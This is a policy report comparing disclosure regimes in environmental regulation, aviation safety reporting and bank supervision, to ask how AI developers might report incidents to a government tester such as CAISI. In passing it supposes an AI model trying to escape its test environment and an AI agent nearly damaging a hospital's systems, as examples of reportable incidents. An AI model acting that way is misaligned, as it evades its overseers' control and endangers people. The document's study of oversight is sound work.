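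Batrancea and colleagues tested the idea in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations* (2019). Participants read about an invented country whose tax authority was described as trustworthy or untrustworthy and as powerful or weak, then said how they would behave as taxpayers there. Both trust and power made people more inclined to pay, though power made less difference where trust was already high. Willing cooperation was highest with trusted authorities, and enforced cooperation was highest with powerful ones.

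If the same holds for AI testers, a trusted tester could acquire powers and keep most of the cooperation it already has, though it might not gain much more. Developers could become less candid with a distrusted tester even if it acquired no powers. CAISI may be at risk of this as its staff move closer to the White House.

The participants gave hypothetical answers, as in the Jena questionnaire. If such answers exaggerate resentment of power, they should have made power look worse than it is, yet power still increased cooperation. The larger problem is that "willing" cooperation here means gladly paying tax that the law already requires, which falls short of candor. Someone could do that and still never mention a doubtful deduction that nobody asked about.

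### Companies that report their own violations

Evidence from companies is more relevant to the question. Under the Audit Policy it introduced in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives the penalty if a facility finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The agency also loosely assures the facility that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a working paper by Toffel and Short (2008), reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations this way between 1997 and 2003.

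Short and Toffel's earlier article, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), examines why facilities report their own violations. It compares disclosures under the policy with records of regulators' activity. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, if it had singled out their industry for closer attention, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

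The agency was quite open about the threat when it invited small steel mills to report violations. It told them that this was an opportunity to comply before it and the states began inspecting more often. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarizes this research as showing that companies come clean mostly "when they fear they will get caught." It adds that regulators have to spend substantial resources on enforcement to get companies to take part.

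Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, found the same pattern among American facilities that handle hazardous waste. Facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose violations than those they rarely inspected. This fits the disclosure model, in which a higher chance of discovery makes disclosure more attractive, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that firm enforcement silences companies.

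However, a 2006 analysis that treated disclosure under the Audit Policy as a rational choice by the company found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased it. Outside environmental law, Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected misstated earnings. Companies were more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal sanctions from regulators. A correction to investors differs from a confidential warning to an official, and it can cost a company far more on the stock market. But the finding supports the view that AI developers would respond better to one another's example than to a law, since there are so few frontier developers that each can easily see what the others disclose.

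The pollution studies also don't show what happens when an agency with no powers gains some, which is the comparison that matters most for AI testing. Every facility in them faced an agency that could already inspect and fine it, and the studies show that companies report more when such an agency uses its powers more. Horne's warning about regulators concerns the change from having no powers to having some, so differences in inspection rates can't test it.

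### What companies chose to disclose

Companies reported many violations, but most disclosures in the early years concerned reporting violations, such as a missing form about chemical emissions. Some were more serious, such as illegal shipments of hazardous waste and failures to install required pollution controls. The economists Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose 2004 study Toffel and Short discuss, suggested that companies don't report significant violations because the policy is a "bad deal" for them.

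The policy's rules may partly explain this. They exclude violations that caused serious harm or may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment to public health or the environment." They also exclude repeats of recent violations and anything a facility discovers through monitoring that the law already requires. The policy therefore offers the least protection to companies with the worst findings, which have the most to fear.

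An AI law that copied these conditions would have similar gaps. A near miss in which an AI agent almost damaged a hospital's systems could count as an imminent danger, in which case the developer would get no leniency for reporting it. And if the law required certain tests, a developer would get no credit for promptly reporting the results. Both exclusions are understandable in pollution law, where officials don't want to forgive serious harm or reward companies for doing what the law already requires. But they would remove the incentive to make many of the reports most useful to a government tester that mainly wants information.

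Few facilities took up the offer. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities that the agency regulated disclosed a violation. The agency inspected or evaluated about 21,000 that year. Many of the facilities that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to report, so the figures don't measure the share of violations that companies concealed. Still, leniency did not lead to widespread disclosure, even in a system with inspectors and fines.

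### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports an agency receives depends on how many violations exist, how many of them the company finds and how many of those it reports. Suppose a company has 100 violations, finds 40 and reports a quarter of what it finds. The agency receives 10 reports. If an inspection frightens the managers into searching harder, so that they find 80 violations and still report a quarter, the agency receives 20 reports, although the company is no more willing to report what it finds. If the managers instead fix half the violations, find 20 of the remaining 50 and report half of those, the agency still receives 10 reports, although the company has fewer violations and is more willing to report them.

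The disclosures in *Coerced Confessions* may not reflect greater candor. Inspectors often go where they expect trouble, so the facilities they visit may have more violations to disclose. The inspection might also teach managers what to look for. A government tester should welcome that, because it is the opposite of strategic ignorance, but it would mean managers were searching more rather than being more candid.

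Comparing disclosed violations with those that officials discovered partly solves the problem. Stretesky and Gabriel did this in 2005 for the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Toffel and Short report that the study found violators in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to have reported themselves than to have been caught. This is striking because frequent inspections should by themselves increase the number of companies caught, making self-reporters a smaller share of the total. The comparison still misses every violation that neither the company nor an inspector revealed, and those matter most for measuring concealment.

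AI testers will probably have more trouble than pollution inspectors, who can at least count barrels and compare the number with a permit. Testers could better estimate what share of serious problems a developer reports by looking for such problems in a random sample of its training records and checking how many it had already reported. They would need the developer's consent or the power to demand the records.

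### Whether companies that confess improve

Self-reports may be a poor guide to companies' later behavior if companies make them mainly to please officials. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the final version of the pair's follow-up study, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves went on to have better compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these facilities, which the results suggest was reasonable.

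The 2008 version gives more detail about which facilities improved, using federal inspection records from 1991 to 2003 and reports of one-time toxic releases, such as spills from an overfilled tank. On average, facilities that committed to checking themselves later had fewer such accidents. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities whose records were already clean, and none at those with a history of problems. Consistent with this, regulators inspected the clean facilities less after a disclosure but did not significantly change how they treated the others.

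In the hazardous waste data, by contrast, Stafford found that facilities with poor records got the larger reduction in inspections. Officials evidently interpret self-reports differently. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a self-report as a "red flag." Of the two inspectors whose views they describe, one would be less suspicious of a company that had self-reported and the other would be more suspicious, and a company deciding whether to report can't know which inspector it will get.

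A fall in violations could merely reflect fewer inspections, which are the reward for disclosing, because inspectors who visit a facility less often find fewer violations even if nothing has improved. Accident figures avoid this problem, but they rely on the facilities' own reports. Managers also choose whether to disclose, and those who do may already have been cleaning up for other reasons. Another study, of 178 chemical plants, found similar trends in emissions whether or not a plant had used the Audit Policy, and that formal enforcement was the best predictor of lower emissions.

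Toffel and Short's explanation for why a confession might be informative depends on confessing being risky. A company that admits to breaking the law invites attention, which one with worse secrets may not dare to do, so the admission helps officials pick out the companies that deserve some trust. A reporting duty for AI developers would weaken this signal, because good and bad developers alike would have to file. But the signal is also weak when a developer voluntarily tells a tester with no powers about a minor flaw. The developer risks little, so officials should be slow to conclude that it is hiding nothing else.

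### How much immunity

American state laws offer some evidence on how much protection to give companies that audit themselves. Some states granted a privilege, which keeps the results of an internal audit out of legal proceedings, and some granted immunity from penalties for violations that a company disclosed. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution and government inspections across industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both, but more sweeping immunity increased both, because companies that expected no penalty had less reason to prevent pollution.

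Guerrero and Innes measured pollution rather than self-reported violations, so a change in companies' willingness to report can't by itself explain their result. But states chose their own laws, and the states that granted sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways that affected pollution. The result is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's rule that full immunity is too generous unless officials had almost no chance of finding the violation.

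For AI developers, that chance may really be close to zero for some events during training, so they might need more generous protection than polluters do. Aviation has long offered immunity to people who report incidents, but a pilot who reports a mistake was usually on the aircraft and has a personal reason to prevent the next one. The danger that Guerrero and Innes found arises when a company can use the protection to avoid paying for harm to other people. An AI law could reduce that danger by barring officials from using a developer's disclosure as evidence against it, while still letting them penalize the underlying failure if they proved it independently.

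## Aviation safety reporting

The United States has had a rule of roughly this kind for aviation since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can send confidential reports of dangerous incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may not use these reports to punish the people who wrote them, though it can still investigate what it learns elsewhere. Reporting is voluntary, as sharing information with AI testers mostly is. But the FAA also inspects airlines, fines them and suspends pilots' licenses.

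### Why NASA collects the reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in northern Virginia on its way into Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from controllers. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction, begun to descend and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines.

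The FAA responded in 1975 with its own reporting program. According to an agency chronology reprinted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the FAA promised not to discipline pilots or controllers who reported promptly, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct. Few reports came in. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) explains that most aviation organizations opposed the program because they distrusted the FAA. They had helped with an earlier study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out the data.

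In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power over pilots and was already studying human error in flying. The FAA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and the models of aircraft out of the database. The organizations then recommended the system to their members, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. NASA received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to Billings, who later managed the project. The system's designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but by 1979 it was getting more than 5,000.

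Eisenbraun says this increase seems to confirm that immunity is vital. But the FAA's own program had offered immunity too, so the more important change was probably who received the reports. The pilots' and controllers' organizations had also gone from opposing the program to promoting it, and the new waiver protected everyone involved in an incident if anyone reported it. Even so, the increase is good evidence for Richard Horne's view that people talk more freely to an agency that can't punish them. It also shows that such an agency can win people's trust while a regulator with full powers works alongside it.

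The FAA had another conflict of interest, because it ran air traffic control and near collisions reflected badly on it. In the 1980s it cited falling numbers of near collisions as a sign of safety, until a consumer group found that many reports had never reached its database. The FAA then raised its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, according to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*.

### What happens to a report

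A pilot, or a lawyer with aviation experience, first reads each report for NASA. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. These reports keep the reporter's name, and the FAA gets a copy. This first reader also looks for urgent dangers but doesn't check whether the reporter broke a rule.

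If a report is unclear, an analyst phones the reporter. Around 1979, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. The analyst then removes the strip of the form with the reporter's name and deletes anything else that might identify the person. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA aimed to finish this process within 72 hours and destroyed the original report after 45 days, after which it could no longer reveal the reporter's name.

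Eisenbraun describes how this helped at Las Vegas. On a moonless night, controllers told a pilot that he could descend to 3,500 feet and then steered him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. He landed safely and wrote to NASA, which already had a similar report from another pilot. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. Either pilot alone might have attributed the incident to bad luck or blamed himself.

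The FAA was less impressed with the system as a whole. Its administrator, Langhorne Bond, told Congress in 1979 that the agency already knew about most of the problems and that much of NASA's information was nearly a year old. He also complained that nobody could verify a report without knowing its source. Anonymity makes people willing to report, but it also makes their reports harder to investigate. Bond was arguing for a change to the system, and NASA's advisers rated the existing one far more highly. But they too admitted that it had not yet caused significant organizational changes in aviation.

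### What happened when protection shrank

The FAA had already tried temporary immunity. From 1968 it promised not to take enforcement action against people who reported near collisions. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the promise had ended on December 31, 1971. The agency still wanted reports and said it would respond with "positive" rather than disciplinary action, but it no longer guaranteed this.

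According to Eisenbraun, the number of reports then fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the system because it was learning nothing useful. Reporting was voluntary before and after, so the legal change affected only the risk of punishment. But he gives no figures, and his source is 1979 testimony from aviation groups that were fighting to keep immunity in ASRS. A decline is plausible, but its size is unknown.

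Those groups opposed Bond's plan to end what he called "blanket immunity." Under the original rules, if anyone reported an incident to NASA within five days, the FAA could not discipline anyone involved, even if it had learned of the violation from other witnesses. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had to drop 116 others because of this rule. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

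John Burton, the congressman who led the hearings, replied that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of the cases because it failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed. John Winant, who chaired NASA's advisory group, cited a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries, of which only 175 matched a report. Airline pilots were more likely than most people to have used the waiver, so both men's figures could be right.

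In a compromise, the FAA wrote the ban on using the reports into its regulations and kept a narrower waiver of penalties. Today, if the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can investigate and put the violation on record, but it imposes no penalty if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently and reported to NASA within ten days. Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* adds that a pilot can use the waiver only once every five years.

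This reduction in protection did not stop people from reporting. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a total of about 32,000 reports a year by then, most of them from pilots. The 1979 change may have added some reports, as Eisenbraun predicted, because each person involved in an incident now had to file separately to get the waiver. So the increase doesn't prove that people became more candid, but it counts against the idea that any loss of immunity drives reporters away. These reporters were still protected from the FAA using their own words against them, a protection the near-collision reporters had lost.

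ASRS also appeals to pilots partly because the FAA enforces its rules. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, says that pilots often file reports to get the waiver of penalties. A pilot who did not fear the FAA would have no use for the waiver, which fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory of leniency.

### Programs inside the airlines

NASA removes the names from ASRS reports, so an airline can't use them to retrain the pilot who made a mistake. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) makes this possible. An employee reports to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union, and the committee decides how to fix the problem. The employee may get extra training but normally isn't punished, unless the event involved a crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

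American Airlines started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994. By the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 of these programs at more than 70 companies, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). But pilots at four large airlines had stopped taking part: Delta in 2006, and American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. The airline, the union and the FAA all had to agree to renew a program every two years, and they disagreed about whether the airline could ever punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report.

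The government had not made reporting compulsory or threatened the pilots with new penalties. Delta's pilots agreed to return to their program in January 2009, but AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reported that Comair's mechanics had left their program, which their union called "dysfunctional." Voluntary reporting can therefore break down without any new law, and an employer can damage it as much as a regulator can. But these were collective decisions by unions in labor disputes, so they don't show how many individual pilots would have kept reporting.

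Courts also threatened the confidentiality of safety reports. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people aboard. A judge ordered Comair to release its ASAP reports, and a higher judge agreed, because Congress had never passed a law to protect them. The FAA could promise not to use a report, but its promise did not bind a court. An AI developer would face the same problem if it confided in CAISI under an agreement without a statute behind it.

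People in the industry believe that voluntary reporting depends heavily on such protection. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The Foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, and it is hard to count the reports that people would not have filed without it. The 1979 experience with ASRS suggests that the loss depends a lot on which protection is removed.

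Airlines also learn about unreported mistakes through flight operational quality assurance, in which they collect and analyze data that aircraft record during normal flights. If a pilot lands too fast, the airline can see the speed in the recording even if he doesn't admit it. But the recording may not show why he landed too fast, and the airline needs him to explain that.

The voluntary systems never replaced legal duties to report. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, part of its guide for pilots, explains that aircraft operators must file reports with the NTSB after accidents and certain incidents. ASRS expressly left other required reports in place. American aviation therefore can't show how candid people would be in an industry where all reporting was voluntary.

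### Southwest Airlines

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is for companies rather than individuals. An airline or repair station that finds it has broken a rule can tell the FAA, propose a lasting fix and avoid a penalty. The FAA is then supposed to check that the company makes the fix.

On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA had ordered these inspections because an Aloha Airlines 737 had lost a large part of its hull in flight in 1988. The next day, Southwest told the FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline. He should have made sure that Southwest grounded the aircraft, but instead he encouraged it to use the disclosure program. The FAA accepted Southwest's report on March 19.

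Southwest stated that it had by then inspected or grounded the affected aircraft. But the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) found that the airline flew them on 1,451 flights, carrying about 145,000 passengers, in the eight days after it first told the inspector. When Southwest later inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. It had disclosed similar violations before, and between December 2006 and the middle of 2008 it violated four safety directives eight times. The FAA kept accepting the airline's disclosures without making sure that it had solved the underlying problem.

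Southwest told the inspector about the problem within a day, but its formal disclosure was wrong about the most important fact, whether the aircraft were still flying. Prompt disclosure also did not protect passengers, because the official who received it let the flights continue. Someone who judged candor only by how many problems companies volunteered, and how quickly, would have rated this relationship highly despite these failures.

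The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship." The Southwest manager who handled the disclosures had worked for the same FAA inspector until two weeks before joining the airline. A single inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without review by his superiors. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999.

Two other FAA inspectors eventually exposed the affair. One had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003. After he complained about the inspector's conduct, the FAA received a vague anonymous complaint about him and removed him from his oversight duties for five months while it investigated. The FAA later proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million.

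Some of the changes that followed could apply directly to AI. The inspector general wanted a more senior official to review each disclosure and inspectors to check that the company had fixed the problem. The FAA also planned to require senior airline officials to make the disclosures, according to Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses*. This would make it harder for a company to say later that its leaders didn't know. But if an AI developer's executives had to approve every disclosure, an engineer's early hint would probably reach the government late or not at all.

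### Denmark's compulsory reports

In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting compulsory and protected the people who reported. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act had forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), whose author worked for the authority. The accident investigators also stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association described on national television what kept his members from reporting, and Parliament asked the association to explain.

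Danish law requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report defined kinds of incident, and those who don't can be fined. Prosecutors and employers can't use a report to punish someone who filed it within 72 hours. The protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse. The reports are exempt from the freedom of information act, and an official who reveals one commits an offense. Employers can still retrain people or take them off a job if the purpose is safety rather than punishment, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

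The law also makes silence riskier. When a controller directs two aircraft too close together, both the controller and the pilots must report it. The pilots' reports may expose a controller who stays silent, but they can't incriminate one who has also reported. In the disclosure model, the law reduced *L* for those who reported, added a penalty *F* for those who didn't, and raised the chance of discovery *p* by requiring several people to report the same event.

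The best-known result is that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group on safety reporting. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) supports an increase of that scale. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic.

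But most of this 65-fold increase came from kinds of incident that controllers had not previously reported, including small deviations and technical faults. A fairer comparison is the number of reports of aircraft coming too close together, which roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. That is still an impressive increase, and it suggests that controllers had not been reporting most such incidents, unless the incidents themselves became much more common that year.

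Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, but most of that rise may have been a recovery. If their reports had halved after 1997, as the total did, and stayed at that level, a 75% increase would have brought them back to about 88% of the 1996 figure. Removing the threat of exposure could explain most of the rise, even without compulsion.

The increase in reporting lasted. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year. It also learned from them that aircraft were entering runways without permission, mostly on private flights at one airport with a complicated layout. In 2003 the European Union adopted a directive calling for reporting systems that, like this one, were compulsory, confidential and free of punishment.

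Denmark changed too many things at once for anyone to say how much the legal duty contributed to the rise in reporting. The air traffic company also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically, and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists to study the reports and tell each controller what they had found. Any of these changes, or the legal protections, might have persuaded people to report more.

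### Separating compulsion from punishment

The other cases help because, in most of them, the rules on punishment or confidentiality changed while the rules on whether reporting was mandatory, as far as anyone has recorded, did not. Another case comes from the Netherlands, where a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its takeoff in Amsterdam in 1998 when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, writing for Flightglobal, reports that incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half. The prosecution alone apparently frightened controllers into reporting less.

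| Episode | Was reporting compulsory? | What changed | Reports afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| US near collisions, from 1972 | No | Immunity ended | Fell sharply, no figures |
| US reports move to NASA, 1976 | No | New collector, wider immunity | Rose about tenfold |
| NASA system, 1979 | No | Waiver narrowed | Went on rising |
| Denmark, 1997 | No | Confidentiality lost | Halved by 1998 |
| Netherlands, after 1998 | Not recorded | Controllers prosecuted | Halved |
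| Denmark, 2001 | Became compulsory | Confidentiality and protection from punishment added | Pilots' reports up over 75%, close approaches tripled |

People clearly report less when they have reason to fear punishment or publicity. Dekker and Laursen reach the same conclusion from reporting systems more generally, though they rely partly on the Danish case, so their evidence is not fully independent. The effect of making reporting compulsory is much less clear. The Danish case shows that reporting can increase under a duty to report when the law protects reporters. None of these cases shows what happens when a legislature adds a duty to report without changing the risk of punishment, which is the change that opponents of mandatory AI testing fear.

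New Zealand is the closest example of a reporting duty with imperfect legal protection. Its law requires reports of accidents and serious incidents, and the aviation authority generally can't use them to prosecute anyone. But there is an exception for causing "unnecessary danger," and other parts of the law make carelessness an offense. The authority promises to pursue only recklessness, but it told GAIN Working Group E that many people in aviation still think twice before reporting because they can't be sure its director will always keep to this policy. This is only the authority's impression, but it suggests that requiring reports doesn't make people candid when the law still allows prosecution and they don't trust the official in charge to hold back.

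The working group, drawing on earlier research, also thinks voluntary reports are generally better than compulsory ones, since people who volunteer want someone to fix the problem. Compulsory reporters may leave out details for fear of blame, and a duty to report is hard to enforce when nobody else noticed the incident. This supports the part of the candor claim about quality. Denmark's figures can't refute it, because they count reports and show little about how complete each one was.

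Paylor (2007) describes compulsory reporting to Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, as the top layer of a system that does not punish people for honest mistakes. The authority promises not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that it learns about only from a report, unless they involve gross negligence. The department that handles the reports does not regulate companies or individuals. People who are still worried can report confidentially. This makes investigation harder, but the authority would rather have a confidential report than none.

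Countries have separated the collectors of safety reports from the enforcers by using another agency, another department or a legal barrier inside the regulator. NASA's separation was the strongest, because it had its own staff and purposes and soon no longer held reporters' names. An AI tester such as CAISI could play a similar role beside a regulator, but only if enforcers could not obtain what developers told it. CAISI would find that harder to promise because it is part of the Commerce Department.

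### Which programs AI testing resembles

Most of these numbers describe individuals admitting their own mistakes, whereas a frontier developer would be reporting on its product. A pilot fears losing a license or a job, and the regulator and the airline can largely remove that fear by agreeing not to punish him. The government can only waive fines for a developer, which may fear a postponed launch and lost customers more than any fine.

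Anonymity also protects developers much less. Denmark had more than 6,000 license holders, so an anonymous report about a missed instruction could have come from many people. Only about half a dozen companies build the most capable American models, and the technical details would often reveal which one wrote a report. NASA could delete the make of an aircraft and still learn something about how pilots misunderstand controllers. A report about a model that tried to escape its test environment would lose much of its value if it left out how the model worked and what it had access to.

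ASRS is therefore a better model for reporting by a developer's employees than by the developer itself. An engineer who saw a near miss could write to an independent body, which could remove the engineer's name and look for similar accounts from other companies. Bond told Congress that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, so such a system doesn't depend on people reporting their own mistakes. But ASRS protects pilots mainly from the FAA, whereas an AI engineer would mainly fear being fired or sued by the company. Reporting can stop quickly when employees and employers disagree about discipline, as the ASAP disputes show.

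Automatic records of what a model did during training and testing resemble flight-data monitoring. A government tester with access to these records would rely less on the developer's candor to learn that an incident had happened, but would still need the developer's help to understand it. Airlines accepted flight-data monitoring with recordings that mostly stay inside the company. AI developers would probably resist giving similar records to a government, because the records would also reveal how they build their models.

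The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is the closest match for what an AI developer itself tells officials, because a business with a commercial interest in the outcome admits its own failure to a government body. Britain's compulsory scheme is the best match for the subject of the reports, because it requires people who make and repair aircraft, as well as those who fly them, to report defects that could endanger someone. Most of these reports go through the company, which filters them before passing them on. New Zealand adds a useful step for serious incidents. The company must investigate and report the causes within 90 days, so it can't satisfy the law with a short notice alone.

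These closer matches support the candor claim less than the famous figures from ASRS and Denmark seem to. Southwest quickly told a friendly official about a violation, and the program let it keep flying uninspected aircraft without a penalty until other inspectors complained. An AI developer could similarly tell a government tester about a dangerous ability, get credit for openness and release the model anyway.

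## Financial supervision

Bank examiners have powers that no AI tester has. In the United States they can demand almost any record a bank holds and question its officers under oath, and at the largest banks they work full-time in the bank's offices. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Regulators and courts still describe bank examination as a frank conversation, and they give secrecy much of the credit. If compulsion made companies as guarded as opponents of AI testing mandates fear, banks would be among the most guarded companies in the country.

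The secrecy covers what regulators call confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, ratings and warnings. Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017) quotes the rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under these rules the information remains the OCC's property and a bank may not disclose it without written permission, so a bank can't advertise a good rating or tell its shareholders about a bad one. Congress also exempted examination reports from the Freedom of Information Act. In one case the OCC directed a bank's lawyers not to hand over 12 years of reports, even for a judge to inspect privately.

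### Why courts protect these conversations

The leading court decision on this secrecy came from a dispute in which shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a New England banking group, accused its officers of hiding how many of its property loans were failing. The shareholders demanded the regulators' examination reports and the notes of examiners' interviews with bank staff. The regulators refused, citing the bank examination privilege.

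Judge Ginsburg (1992) explained why the privilege exists in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency*. Examiners comment, the bank responds, and the two sides usually settle matters informally. In 1991 the OCC supervised about 3,800 banks and issued only 83 cease-and-desist orders. Informal settlement works only if bankers are forthcoming and examiners are frank, and Ginsburg wrote that these conditions "simply could not be met as well" without the privilege.

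The protection covers examiners' opinions and recommendations but not facts, so it is narrower than this reasoning suggests. The court ordered the regulators to hand over the factual parts of their interview notes, which record what bankers told examiners. If an officer admitted in an interview that certain loans were going bad, the shareholders' lawyers could probably read the admission, though the examiner's opinion of the loans might stay secret.

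A court can also order regulators to reveal the opinions after weighing at least five factors, which include the risk of making government employees timid but not the risk of making bankers timid. The privilege therefore protects examiners' frankness more than banks' candor, although candor is half of the reason for having it. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, later added that judges may not rely only on the Federal Reserve's own confidentiality rules to decide whether a document is privileged. Those rules, like the FAA's promises to Comair's pilots, therefore cannot guarantee confidentiality on their own.

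Ginsburg cited earlier decisions but no evidence that bankers say less when the privilege is weak. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s bulletin, also warns that publicity could inhibit candid communication, citing Ginsburg's opinion. The idea is plausible, but it has been repeated much more often than tested.

A separate statute protects banks more directly. In most American courts, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to one government agency loses the right to withhold it from anyone else, including people suing the company. The statute exempts banks from this rule. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that banks therefore don't have to choose between giving privileged documents to their regulators and keeping those documents out of lawsuits. Regulators can even conduct full interviews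 with a bank's lawyers, according to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*.

The exemption doesn't settle whether a bank has to hand over legal advice. Regulators say they can compel it, and NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they can't. But the exemption does let a bank that wants to be open share the advice with regulators without making it available to people suing the bank.

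This may be the most useful part of the banking system to copy for AI developers. Horne's telecoms executive, with his two lawyers, presumably worried about what others could later do with his words. A similar rule for AI developers would remove a large part of that worry, the risk of private lawsuits, without requiring officials to forgive anything. The existing statute covers only banking authorities, so it doesn't protect a developer that shows CAISI its lawyers' analysis of a near miss.

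### Britain's duty to be open

British law makes candor a duty for financial firms. Principle 11 of the rules for these firms requires them to be open and cooperative with their regulators and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice." Their senior managers have a similar personal duty.

The wording of Principle 11 addresses the objection that no law can list the ambiguous early hints a tester most needs to hear, because it requires firms to disclose whatever the regulator would expect to know. A company therefore can't defend its silence by showing that the matter fell just outside a definition. The drawback is that a firm has to guess what officials will later consider reasonable.

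The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, fined Goldman Sachs's London company £17.5 million in September 2010 after the company failed to tell it about an American investigation. The investigators were examining a mortgage investment called Abacus, and in 2009 they warned Fabrice Tourre, a Goldman employee who had worked on it, that they might bring charges against him. By then Tourre worked in London in a job that required the FSA's approval. Some senior people in the London company knew about the warning, but the FSA learned of the matter only when the American authorities sued in April 2010.

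The FSA accepted that Goldman had not set out to hide anything. The people who knew about the warning had not thought about what it meant for the British regulator, and the people who dealt with the regulator did not know about it. This could easily happen at an AI developer, where a safety engineer may know about a strange result while the person who talks to the government does not. A duty that applies to the whole company gives its managers a reason to make sure that person is told.

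In early 2010 the insurer Prudential was planning to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for about $35.5 billion. At a meeting that February, officials from the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) asked about its strategy in Asia and its plans to raise capital, and Prudential chose not to mention the deal. The FSA learned of it only after the press did. In 2013 the FSA fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million and publicly censured the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam.

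Because Prudential feared a leak, it kept the secret from a regulator that had a legal duty of confidentiality. This suggests that such duties don't fully reassure companies when the stakes are high. An AI developer with an unreleased model might well reason the same way.

In both cases the regulator learned what it had missed because the news became public. The fines show that it will punish silence it discovers, but not how often firms stay silent without being caught, or how many came forward because of the rule.

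### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase withheld much more information, and for longer, from examiners who worked in its buildings. In 2012 a London unit of the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest trades the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

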